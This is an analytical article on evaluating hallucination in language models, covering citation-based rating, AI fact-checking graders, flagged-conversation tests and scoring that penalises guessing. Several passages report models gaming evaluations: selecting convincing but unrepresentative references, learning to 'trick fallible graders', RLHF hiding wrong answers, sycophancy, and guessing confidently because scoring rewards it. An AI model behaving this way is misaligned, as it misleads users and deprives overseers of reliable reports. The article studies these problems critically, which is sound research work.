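| Evidence shown with the reference answer | Rated plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| Passage chosen by a person | 83.5% |
| Sentence with the most similar wording | 51.3% |
| First sentence of the article | 19.1% |
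| Random sentence from the article | 3.5% |

GopherCite's raters almost always rejected a random sentence presented as evidence, even though the answer itself was normally correct, so they were clearly reading the evidence. On Search Arena, irrelevant citations were associated with almost as many extra votes as supporting ones. GopherCite's raters saw a short passage and had to say whether it supported the answer, while Search Arena voters were given links and weren't asked that question. Either difference could explain the different results, and an evaluator can easily provide both the passage and the question.

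### Supported claims that are false

When an answer includes a quotation, raters judge whether it is faithful to the passage rather than whether it is true, which makes an open-domain question something like a closed-domain task. Menick and colleagues showed the difference with TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit false answers. Raters marked 59.3% of GopherCite's answers as plausible and supported. When raters judged the same answers without the quotations, but with lists of correct and incorrect answers, they marked only 22.2% as both truthful and informative.

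When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. In another example, it said that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, based on a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters' comments suggested that they knew such claims were not literally true but still considered them supported. The gap would probably be smaller for ordinary questions, which are less likely to lead to this kind of mistake.

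Other problems would be harder for a rater to notice, such as an error in the cited page, or a model quoting one study and leaving out several that failed to replicate it. Some true statements are also hard to support with a quotation. Menick and colleagues give the example that no American president was ever an AI researcher, which a page is unlikely to state directly.

Training can make selective quotation worse. Nakano and colleagues warned that their method rewarded WebGPT for choosing references that contractors would find convincing, even if those references did not fairly represent the evidence. They also worried that citations made its answers look more authoritative. In one answer, WebGPT relied on an unreliable source when it said that people can make wishes come true by the power of thought.

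### Adjusting the ranking for citations

Search Arena's operators have tried to separate presentation from quality. In a post about the first 7,000 or so votes, Arena said the site randomly showed citations either in each company's own format or in a standard one. This helped hide which company had made the model. The standard format gave models a small advantage (β = 0.044) but hardly changed the ranking.

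The number of citations mattered more. When Arena adjusted for it, the ratings moved closer together and several models shared the same rank. When Arena adjusted for citation count, answer length and the types of website cited all at once, citation count and length both remained significant, so the preference for citations was not just a preference for longer answers.

Adjusting for citation count takes deserved credit away from a model that cites more pages because it searched more carefully. It also treats supporting and irrelevant citations the same. Miroyan and colleagues propose measuring factual accuracy and citation support separately and comparing both with the votes, which would address the problem more directly.

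In a later post, King, Miroyan and Wu described the preference for citations more favorably. They wrote that references make answers feel credible "even if users don't click the links", and presented this as a sign that transparency earns trust. But if users don't open the links, their trust is based on seeing citations rather than on what the sources say.

More votes narrow the margin of error in a model's rating, but they will not correct for any preference voters have for answers with more links. Arena (2026) listed 183,043 votes on its search leaderboard at the end of January, and the top three models had ratings of 1224, 1219 and 1218, with margins of error of 6 or 7 points.

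## From contractors to AI graders on ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's 2022 hallucination rates came from contractors who read answers to API customers' prompts. For its recent models, the company has used prompts from ChatGPT conversations, and a language model with web access has done most of the checking.

OpenAI took an early step in this direction when it evaluated GPT-4 in 2023. It collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as not factual, reviewed them, worked out the correct facts where it could, and compared new answers with those facts. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 at avoiding open-domain hallucinations, which the InstructGPT rate did not count. But the questions came from conversations in which an earlier model had apparently made a mistake and a user had noticed.

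### The GPT-5 test

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test on a much broader set of prompts, chosen to represent real ChatGPT conversations. (A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its safety testing.) Four models answered the prompts with web browsing switched on, as it is by default in ChatGPT. An AI grader with web access extracted the factual claims from each answer and classed any errors it found as major or minor.

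Two of the models were new. The first, gpt-5-thinking, reasons at length before it answers and replaced o3. The second, gpt-5-main, answers quickly and replaced GPT-4o. The table gives the results from OpenAI's chart.

| Model | Claims with any error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
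| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column helps show whether a model became more accurate just by making fewer claims. If every claim was either right or wrong, o3 made about 8.8 claims per answer, 1.1 of them wrong, and gpt-5-thinking made about 7.5, 0.3 of them wrong. Cutting o3's answers to 7.5 claims at the same error rate would have removed only about a fifth of the difference in wrong claims. Per answer, gpt-5-thinking made 0.5 fewer correct claims and nearly 0.8 fewer wrong ones, a trade-off most users would probably accept.

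The trade was less favorable for gpt-5-main. It made about 38% fewer wrong claims per answer than GPT-4o, but also 13% fewer correct ones.

The two error rates are hard to compare because they differ in the severity of the errors they count as well as in unit. The claim-level rate includes minor errors, while the response-level rate counts only answers with a major one, so a reader can't tell how many answers contained any error at all. For gpt-5-thinking, the share could be anywhere from 4.8%, if every minor error appeared in an answer that also had a major one, to about 34%, if no answer had more than one error. In the card's hallucination section, OpenAI does not explain how it distinguished major errors from minor ones.

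It does not give the number of prompts either, so outsiders cannot calculate a margin of error. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the largest gap, the 17 points between o3 and gpt-5-thinking. Even with only 100 independent prompts per model, the margin of error on that difference would be about 9 points.

The prompts may represent ChatGPT as a whole better than they represent what either new model receives. In ChatGPT, a router sends each conversation to the fast model, gpt-5-main, or the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, based partly on how difficult it looks. If the router works as intended, gpt-5-thinking gets harder questions than the average prompt and gpt-5-main gets easier ones. Users of gpt-5-thinking might then see an error rate above 4.8%, and users of gpt-5-main might see one below 11.6%.

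OpenAI also tested the models on questions from two public collections, LongFact and FActScore, which call for detailed answers about people, places and other subjects. The grader, o3, listed the relevant claims in each answer, checked them in batches of ten with a browsing tool, and marked each one true, false or unsure. gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, whether or not the models could browse.

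When o3 grades its own answers, any bias is most likely in its own favor, because a model may repeat a mistaken belief when it checks a claim. Such a bias could not explain why o3 did worse. Outsiders can run this test because the questions are public and OpenAI published its grading instructions, but they can't repeat tests that use private ChatGPT conversations.

### What 75% agreement means

To validate the grader it used on ChatGPT prompts, OpenAI had people independently judge claims the grader had extracted. Their judgments matched the grader's on 75% of the claims. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did, which gave the company confidence in using it.

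An agreement rate of 75% looks oddly low given the error rates in the table. A person who marked every claim correct without reading any would have agreed with the grader on 87% of GPT-4o's claims and 95% of gpt-5-thinking's. If the people had checked an ordinary mix of claims, of which the grader flagged 10%, a 25% disagreement rate would mean that claims they flagged and the grader passed made up at least 15% of the total. They would then have rejected more claims than the grader did, and many of the claims they rejected would presumably have been true.

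More likely, OpenAI deliberately included many claims that the grader had flagged. This is a sensible way to check a grader when errors are rare, but it makes the agreement rate depend heavily on the share of flagged claims in the sample.

Suppose people checked 100 claims that the grader had flagged and 100 that it had passed, and agreed with it on 150 of the 200, or 75%. If all 50 disagreements were over flagged claims, people would have confirmed only half of the grader's flags, and o3's error rate by their standard would fall from 12.7% to about 6%. If all 50 were over passed claims, the error rate by their standard would be about 56%.

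OpenAI's description of the disagreements suggests that the first case is closer to what happened. The true rate would then depend on who was right about the 50 disputed claims. If the grader was right about 38 of them (76%, the same share that SAFE got right in its disagreements with human fact-checkers), o3's rate would be about 11%.

In this procedure, the final standard is the judgment of whoever at OpenAI inspected the disagreements between the grader and the people who checked its claims. The company does not say how many disagreements they read, how often they sided with the grader, or whether they knew which verdict came from the grader. An inspector who sees a grader's verdict with reasons and links, next to a person's verdict with neither, may well find the grader more convincing.

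Inspecting disagreements also can't reveal errors that both the grader and the person missed. For example, a model with web access may repeat a mistake from a website, and the grader and the person may both find that website and accept the claim. People also didn't look for claims that the grader had failed to extract.

### Whether the improvement survives a weak grader

These gaps matter more for the rates than for the comparison between models. If the grader never flagged a correct claim by mistake, gpt-5-thinking would be no more accurate than o3 only if the grader caught its errors about a third as often as o3's (4.5 / 12.7, or 35%). In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where RLHF made wrong answers harder to spot, people caught the trained model's wrong answers a little under 60% as often as the original model's. A drop of that size would shrink gpt-5-thinking's improvement over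 o3 but not eliminate it.

False alarms would have the opposite effect. If the grader caught 90% of wrong claims and wrongly flagged 3% of correct ones, correcting for rater error would give true rates of about 11% for o3 and 1.7% for gpt-5-thinking, an improvement of 85% instead of the reported 65%. When true rates are this low, even a low false-alarm rate can account for most of what a grader flags, so further progress is hard to measure unless graders also improve.

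A more serious problem would arise if a developer trained a model with the same grader it later used for testing. The model could learn to make claims that the grader can't refute, much as a model can learn to please human raters. OpenAI did train with an automatic score of this kind to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user. It scored answers to conversations that resembled real ones and used the scores as rewards. The card does not make clear whether OpenAI also used the factuality grader in training. In its discussion of deception, OpenAI warns that models may learn to "'trick' fallible graders" because successful attempts earn a high reward.

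OpenAI also checked its sycophancy results against live use, a step missing from the hallucination results. On a fixed set of prompts, gpt-5-main's sycophancy score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In a random sample of answers from early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users, so the fixed test had predicted the change fairly well. A similar check on hallucination would show whether the gains persist when users ask follow-up questions and react to the model's answers.

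### Tests on flagged conversations

In 2026 OpenAI relied much more on prompts it chose for their difficulty. *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), its March announcement of an update to ChatGPT's most-used model, gave results from two tests that used such prompts. One used anonymized conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The other covered higher-stakes subjects such as medicine, law and finance.

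OpenAI reported similar tests for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gave results for that model's replacements, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows how much lower each new model's error rate was than that of the model or models before it.

| New model | Compared with | Flagged conversations | High-stakes prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant, with web access | Prior models | 22.5% lower | 26.8% lower |
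| GPT-5.3 Instant, without web access | Prior models | 9.6% lower | 19.7% lower |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% lower | 52.5% lower |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.5 Instant | About 30% lower | Over 60% lower |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 Instant | About 60% lower | About 60% lower |

These are all relative reductions, so without the underlying rates, "22.5% lower" could mean a fall from 40% to 31% or from 4% to 3.1%. For GPT-5.3 Instant, the reductions were larger with web access, so some of the improvement may come from better use of search results. OpenAI says the model became better at balancing online information with its existing knowledge.

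OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), published a day before the announcement, has no section on hallucination and so gives no method or sample size for any of these figures. It reports that GPT-5.3 Instant scored 54.1% on HealthBench, a test that grades answers to 5,000 realistic health conversations, slightly below the 55.4% of its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Instant. The tests measure different things, since an answer can avoid false statements and still fail to ask about an important symptom. But a customer who read only that hallucinations had fallen by 26.8% in fields including medicine might have expected better health advice overall.

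On flagged conversations, GPT-5.3 Instant with web access had 77.5% of its predecessors' hallucination rate, GPT-5.5 Instant had 62.7% of GPT-5.3 Instant's rate, and GPT-5.6 Sol had about 40% of GPT-5.5 Instant's. If these figures could be multiplied together, the final rate would be 19% of the original, a total reduction of about 81% in roughly five months.

The calculation assumes that each test used the same prompts, grader and measure, but OpenAI does not say that they did. The flagged set may have changed as users flagged newer models' mistakes. OpenAI also updated GPT-5.5 Instant in June, so the August baseline may not have been the version it first announced. OpenAI warns in the August card that scores on its safety tests are generally not comparable between cards, because its datasets and graders change.

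The August card describes the hallucination tests in more detail than the two earlier announcements. It adds a third set of prompts, representative of ChatGPT conversations that rely heavily on facts. On this set, Sol's error rate was about 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's, and Luna's was about 30% lower. An AI grader with web access checked the answers to all three sets. OpenAI measured the share of claims with an error and the share of answers with at least one error. The second measure counts minor errors as well as major ones, so it can't be compared directly with the response-level figures for GPT-5.

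OpenAI chose difficult prompts so that the tests would stay sensitive to improvements. It states that the rates in this card do not show how often ChatGPT makes errors in ordinary use.

Answer length could also have affected the response-level results. OpenAI adjusts its health scores for length because a longer answer has more chances to earn points. Sol's answers on HealthBench averaged 1,514 characters, compared with 1,922 for GPT-5.5 Instant, according to the August card. If Sol's answers were also shorter in the hallucination tests, that alone would have lowered its share of answers with an error. OpenAI included a count of correct claims for GPT-5 but does not mention one in its description of the August tests.

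### Why flagged prompts fail less often the second time

A user flags a conversation because the model made an error in it once. But language models' answers vary, so the same model might answer the same prompt correctly on another attempt.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 prompts. Half are easy, and it makes an error on 10% of them. The other half are harder, and it makes an error on 50% of them. That gives errors on 50 easier prompts and 250 harder ones. An evaluator then retests the same model on those 300 prompts. This time it makes errors on 5 of the easier prompts and 125 of the harder ones, or 130 out of 300 (43%).

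The model has not changed, but its error rate on these prompts has fallen from 100% to 43%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Some of the prompts were in the test because the model got them wrong by chance the first time, and such errors usually don't recur. An evaluator who compared a new model's answers with the old model's recorded failures would find an improvement of 57% even if the two models were identical.

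The remedy is to have the old model answer every prompt again and grade both models' new answers the same way. OpenAI appears to do this. It compares error rates between models, and says its figures for earlier models come from their latest versions and may differ from those it published at launch. So regression to the mean probably doesn't explain the reductions in the table.

### How the test can still favor a new model

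Rerunning the old model removes the effect of bad luck, but the prompts still come disproportionately from subjects on which the old model does poorly. A new model may have different weaknesses, which the prompts were not selected to expose.

Suppose the new model also makes errors on 10% of one half of the prompts and 50% of the other half, but its harder half is unrelated to the old model's. Both models have an overall error rate of 30%. On the 300 flagged prompts, the old model makes errors 43% of the time, as before. The new model makes errors 30% of the time, because these prompts are no harder than average for it. The evaluator reports a 31% reduction, although the models are equally accurate.

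Real models from one company probably share many weaknesses, which would make the advantage smaller. If three-quarters of the prompts that were hard for the old model were also hard for the new one, the new model would make errors on 37% of the flagged prompts, and the apparent reduction would be 15%. That is larger than the 9.6% reported for GPT-5.3 Instant without web access and not far below the 22.5% reported with web access. These examples are a reason to treat the smaller improvements cautiously, though they don't show that the improvements were illusory. A reduction of about 60%, like Sol's, would be much harder to explain this way. Sol also did about as well on the set of factuality-heavy prompts, which OpenAI did not select for past failures.

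The size of the bias depends on which model wrote the flagged answers. If it was the baseline model, the new model gets the full advantage. If it was a much older model, the baseline and the new model may benefit about equally. OpenAI says the conversations came from users of its "prior models" and does not give the share from each one. An evaluator could correct for the bias by also collecting prompts on which the new model had failed, then giving both sets to both models. In the example with unrelated weaknesses, the new model would look worse on the second set by as much as it looked better on the first, and the evaluator would see that neither model was better overall.

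The new model could have a further advantage if its training data included some of the test conversations or very similar ones. A developer has an obvious reason to train on conversations in which users reported errors.

Even a real improvement may look larger on flagged prompts than in ordinary use. Suppose 5% of ordinary prompts are hard. The old model makes errors on 50% of the hard prompts and 10% of the rest. A new model lowers the rate on hard prompts to 30% but doesn't improve on the others. In ordinary use, the error rate falls from 12% to 11%, a relative reduction of 8%. When both models generate new answers to prompts that the old model once got wrong, the rate falls from 18% to 14%, a relative reduction of 23%.

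Users can also flag only the errors they notice. Someone who watched a match can easily spot a wrong result, but an invented legal citation may go unreported unless somebody looks it up. The AI grader checks every claim in a new answer, so it can find errors the user would have missed. The flagged conversations will still tend to be about subjects that users know something about. The high-stakes test partly makes up for this because OpenAI chose its prompts by subject.

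Difficult prompts are still useful in practice because an evaluator needs fewer of them to detect an improvement. If 4.8% of answers contain a major error, as for gpt-5-thinking on representative prompts, an evaluator would need about 3,400 prompts per model before a 20% relative reduction in errors exceeded the margin of error. If the old model makes errors 43% of the time, as in the first example, about 245 prompts per model are enough. A developer comparing many versions of a model each week could reasonably use the smaller test, as long as it also ran a larger one on ordinary prompts before telling users how accurate the model was.

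### GPT-6 Astra's hallucination figures

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has only one test, on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged. OpenAI measured whether each new answer contained any error and whether it repeated the error the user had reported. It found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported ones. The improvement was largest when the models had little time to reason. OpenAI again warns that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in ordinary use.

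The repeated-error measure is useful for checking whether OpenAI has fixed a known problem, but it isn't enough on its own. The chatbot that gave three different wrong birthdays for Adam Tauman Kalai would have scored perfectly on it if a user had flagged the first date, because the next two were different. Selection also affects this measure most. Every reported error came from an earlier model, so a new model can avoid repeating it by making different mistakes.

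OpenAI kept this kind of test for later models. It published an update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), on October 7, and introduced GPT-6.1 Terra in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on October 26. Both documents list only performance in cases flagged by users under hallucinations. *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17.

The most widely visible number for Astra came from a different document, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra*. A table in the announcement gives results on an "internal hallucination benchmark" of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) used archived copies of the page to show that these numbers had changed during the launch.

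| Version of the announcement | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra's rate relative to Sol's |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 3, 2:23 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% | 66% lower |
| September 3, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% | 79% lower |
| September 4, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% | 66% lower |

The page already showed the lower figures by the time most people could open it. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. They also pointed out that a company can quickly rerun a test under different conditions and that better scores help its marketing.

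An OpenAI spokesperson replied that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the run. The company said it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate of how the available models perform. The updates did not surprise Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, since the details of a test often change in the last days before a launch. He said he would like companies to report what changed in a test whenever they revise a score.

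Many tests can reasonably be described as having noise of a few points, but that much noise matters far more when the rate is only 4.2%. A change of 2.2 points cut Astra's reported rate in half. If OpenAI had rerun the test on independent items, chance alone could plausibly have produced a change that large only with fewer than about 475 items. But the later changes don't look random. Both models' rates fell together and then returned exactly to their original values, which suggests that OpenAI was choosing between two existing sets of results. It might have had a good reason to prefer one set, such as a mistake in the settings for the other, but it didn't explain in its reply what was wrong with the lower figures.

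It is also unclear what the benchmark measures. Forlini calls 4.2% Astra's hallucination rate, but OpenAI lists it in a table about alignment, beside tests of whether the model respects restrictions. Elsewhere in the announcement, OpenAI says that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to make inaccurate statements about its own capabilities in a "capability-hallucination evaluation". The ratio of 12.2% to 4.2% is 2.9, so this is probably the same test. If so, the 4.2% is not comparable to the 4.5% reported for gpt-5-thinking.

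If so, the figure concerns statements such as a false claim to have access to a tool. These are hallucinations too, and they can cause real trouble for someone relying on the model to complete a task, but their rate is weak evidence of how often Astra gets a date or a drug dose wrong. The 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking came from all kinds of factual claims in answers to representative prompts, so the two numbers do not show a trend.

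According to the announcement, its scores are each model's maximum at any level of reasoning effort. For hallucinations, that presumably means the lowest rate, though the wording is ambiguous. In August, by contrast, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings available in ChatGPT because most people use the model that way. Someone who asks Astra a quick question may therefore get a less reliable answer than the published figure implies.

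A buyer also cannot use the benchmark to compare companies. The table in the announcement includes three of Anthropic's Claude models and one of Google's Gemini models, but OpenAI left the hallucination row blank for all four. Neither competitor could fill in its scores without OpenAI's prompts and grader.

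## How the rate changes when a model may say it does not know

A model can lower its error rate by declining to answer, because a reply with no factual claims contains no factual errors. How much this changes the published rate depends on what the evaluator divides the errors by.

The difference can be large on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, quote one about the years in which the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. A grader marks each answer as right, wrong or an abstention. In *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI compared two of its smaller models on this test. The older one, o4-mini, answered almost every question, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on just over half. The last two rows of the table are calculated from OpenAI's figures.

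| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 22% | 24% |
| Abstentions | 52% | 1% |
| Errors, as a share of all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Errors, as a share of questions the model attempted | 54% | 76% |
| Errors, as a share of questions the model did not get right | 33% | 99% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead. For every hundred questions, it gave two more right answers and 49 more wrong ones.

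Dividing false answers by all questions gives the number of false answers a user can expect per hundred similar questions. Dividing by attempted questions shows how far to trust an answer once the model has given one. gpt-5-thinking-mini looks much less impressive by this measure, since more than half its answers were wrong even though it had skipped the questions it was least sure of. OpenAI's claim-level rates for ChatGPT conversations also work this way, because they count only claims a model makes. Dividing by the questions a model did not get right shows how often it gave a false answer when it could have abstained.

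Kalai and colleagues later ran both models on SimpleQA again, this time calling the newer one GPT-5-mini. With no added instruction, it got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. When told that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should make its best guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. The same model's errors rose from 25% to 98% of the questions it did not get right. If its original answers stayed the same, the extra guesses were right about 9% of the time. With this instruction it was slightly more accurate than o4-mini, which scored 20.2%, so o4-mini's earlier lead probably came from guessing more often.

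### The rate that AA-Omniscience reports

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark called AA-Omniscience, which measures how much models know and how often they guess. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

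In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues reported that Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39% each, but hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. These rates exclude the questions a model got right, so Grok 4 answered about 39% of all questions wrongly and GPT-5 about 49%. The 81% is compatible with the 4.5% of claims that OpenAI's grader marked wrong for gpt-5-thinking in ChatGPT conversations, because the benchmark excludes correct answers from the rate and its questions are much harder.

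Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives results for a revised set of 3,000 questions, introduced in October 2026. Most models score lower than on the first version because the company removed questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, has the best accuracy, 79%, and the best net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable 5.2 must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That implies a hallucination rate of about 57%, since it did not answer 21% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 12 of those 21 percentage points.

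Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. Both gave wrong answers to at most 4% of all questions, a smaller share than Fable 5.2, though they also gave fewer correct answers. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, is next at 8%. On the original question set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, at 1%.

OpenAI has argued that recognizing its limits may be easier for a small model. For example, a model that has no knowledge of Māori can simply say so, whereas one with a little knowledge has to estimate how reliable that knowledge is. But a model that abstained on every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so a low rate means little unless accuracy is also reported.

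With this denominator, a very accurate model's hallucination rate can also rise when the model improves. Suppose Fable 5.2 correctly answered one more question in every hundred instead of abstaining. It would have 80 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 8 abstentions or partial answers, and its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60% with no new errors. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy counts for 10% of the company's overall index and the hallucination rate for 5%. With those weights, the extra right answer would lower Fable 5.2's index by about 0.04 points. Its net score would rise from 67 to 68.

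### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues begin with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They argue that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a model that has only been pretrained should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Their proof extends earlier work by Kalai and Vempala. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this earlier work has no independent notion of truth. Under its definition, a model trained on text from Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

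Later training could teach the model to admit uncertainty, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can't lower a model's score, however unsure it is. A model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while one that says "I don't know" gets nothing. Developers use such scores to choose data, training methods and finished models, so Kalai and colleagues expect them to end up with models that guess.

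"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which an AI grader scores answers to real users' chats from 1 to 10. Even there, a model that says it doesn't know might get 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with factual errors could get 5 or 6.

The remedy they propose is an old one from school exams, a penalty for wrong answers. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is p, then:

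expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

Answering has an expected score above zero only when the model's probability of being right, p, is greater than the threshold, t. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, 75% means 3 points, and 90% means 9 points. A model that is 60% sure should therefore answer when the penalty is 1, for an expected gain of 0.2 points, but abstain when it is 3, because it would lose 0.6 points on average by answering. AA-Omniscience's net score uses a penalty of 1, so answering raises the expected score whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong.

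Even a small penalty for errors would reverse the ranking in OpenAI's SimpleQA example. At 0.05 points per error, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score 20.7 per hundred questions and o4-mini 20.3. At a full point per error, they would score −4 and −51, both lower than the 0 a model would get by always abstaining.

Penalties for wrong answers are common in research on hallucination, but the questions usually don't mention them. OpenAI proposed stating the penalty in each question so that a model could adjust to it, as a student does in an exam. It also wanted developers to add penalties to the benchmarks they already use. OpenAI argued that a separate hallucination test would have little influence if hundreds of other tests kept rewarding guesses.

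### A trial with four models

Kalai and colleagues tested how the choice of score affects a simple method for reducing hallucination. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows the results when the questions did not mention scoring. The error figures are the difference between each model's accuracy and its score with a 1-point penalty.

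| Model | Right, without the check | Right, with the check | Wrong, without the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed far more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer judged on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the check improved every model's score at every penalty they tried, including zero.

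Abstaining makes no sense when errors carry no penalty, so in that setting the researchers replaced the check with a step in which the model picked the better of its two answers. The zero-penalty result therefore shows that a second attempt can improve accuracy, but not that abstaining stops hurting accuracy once a model knows the rules.

Stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough, either. Without the check, all four scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. A rule such as "answer if you are more than 75% sure" helps only if the model can accurately estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

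### Objections to the argument

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how confident they want a model to be, which is a serious limitation for anyone evaluating a deployed chatbot. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini were almost indistinguishable when told to guess, but a user who gave no instruction would have received 21 wrong answers per hundred questions from GPT-5-mini and 77 from o4-mini. A test that always states the penalty for errors would miss that difference. Penalizing errors without telling the model would reveal it, but the evaluator would then have to decide how large the penalty should be.

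No single penalty for a wrong answer suits every question, because an invented weight limit for an elevator does more harm than an invented meaning for an acronym. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but don't specify how much better each is than the next.

The three categories also don't cover many of the answers a careful person would give. "Sometime in autumn" is a useful answer to a question about a birthday, and a model writing a biography can omit a date it has low confidence in without abstaining from the whole task. SimpleQA has one correct answer per question, so it can't measure how well a model handles this kind of uncertainty in the longer answers people often want from chatbots.

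The claim that accuracy scores cause hallucination also needs better evidence. The trial shows which method a given score would favor, but not how developers choose between models. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it was slightly less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, and then advertised its lower error rate. Artificial Analysis now includes the hallucination rate in its main index, at half the weight of accuracy. Accuracy scores may well encourage guessing, but developers have other reasons to reduce it, including complaints from users.

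### When a rater compares a guess with an abstention

Human preferences can create the same incentive. Suppose a rater sees two replies to a factual question, one with a specific answer and the other saying "I don't know". The rater chooses the specific answer unless they notice that it is wrong. If raters never mistake a right answer for a wrong one, then:

chance that the guess wins = 1 − sensitivity × (1 − p)

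Here sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that raters catch, and p is again the chance that the guess is right. With perfect raters, a guess wins more often than it loses if p is above 50%, the same threshold as under a 1-point penalty. If raters catch 80% of errors, the threshold falls to about 38%. If they catch fewer than half, even a guess that is certain to be wrong wins more often than it loses.

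In an experiment by Hosking and colleagues, paid raters caught at most 21% of the answers with factual errors when the model had no instruction about tone. Raters who caught 21% of errors would prefer a wrong answer to an honest "I don't know" 79% of the time, and training on those choices would teach a model to guess.

Some real raters would distrust a specific answer to an obscure question, and others would reward a model for admitting ignorance. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether preference data are biased against expressions of uncertainty.

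### Hedged answers in preference data

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four public preference datasets for phrases that express doubt, such as "I think", and phrases that express certainty, such as "I'm sure". One dataset was synthetic, and another was the WebGPT comparisons. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones.

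This bias is small, since raters still chose about 47% of the texts that expressed doubt. It may also partly reflect differences in accuracy, which the comparison does not hold constant. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models multiple-choice questions, 32% of the answers that expressed doubt were right, compared with 53% of those that expressed certainty. If the same was true of the texts in the preference datasets, raters may have rejected some hedged answers because they were less accurate.

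A second test avoids this problem by measuring how a reward model scores different phrasings. The researchers took an open reward model trained on these datasets and gave it replies to questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03 points, expressions of certainty 0.82, and expressions of doubt −1.86. Under the usual formula for turning rewards into preferences, the 5.89-point gap between plain statements and expressions of doubt means that a rater should prefer the plain statement 99.7% of the time. The human choices showed no preference that strong. The reward model may have exaggerated a weak preference, or its scores for very short replies may be unreliable.

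Zhou and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. Pretrained GPT-3 and a supervised version expressed doubt more often than certainty, while text-davinci-003, a version trained with RLHF, expressed certainty more often than doubt. These models are old and may have differed in ways other than the use of RLHF.

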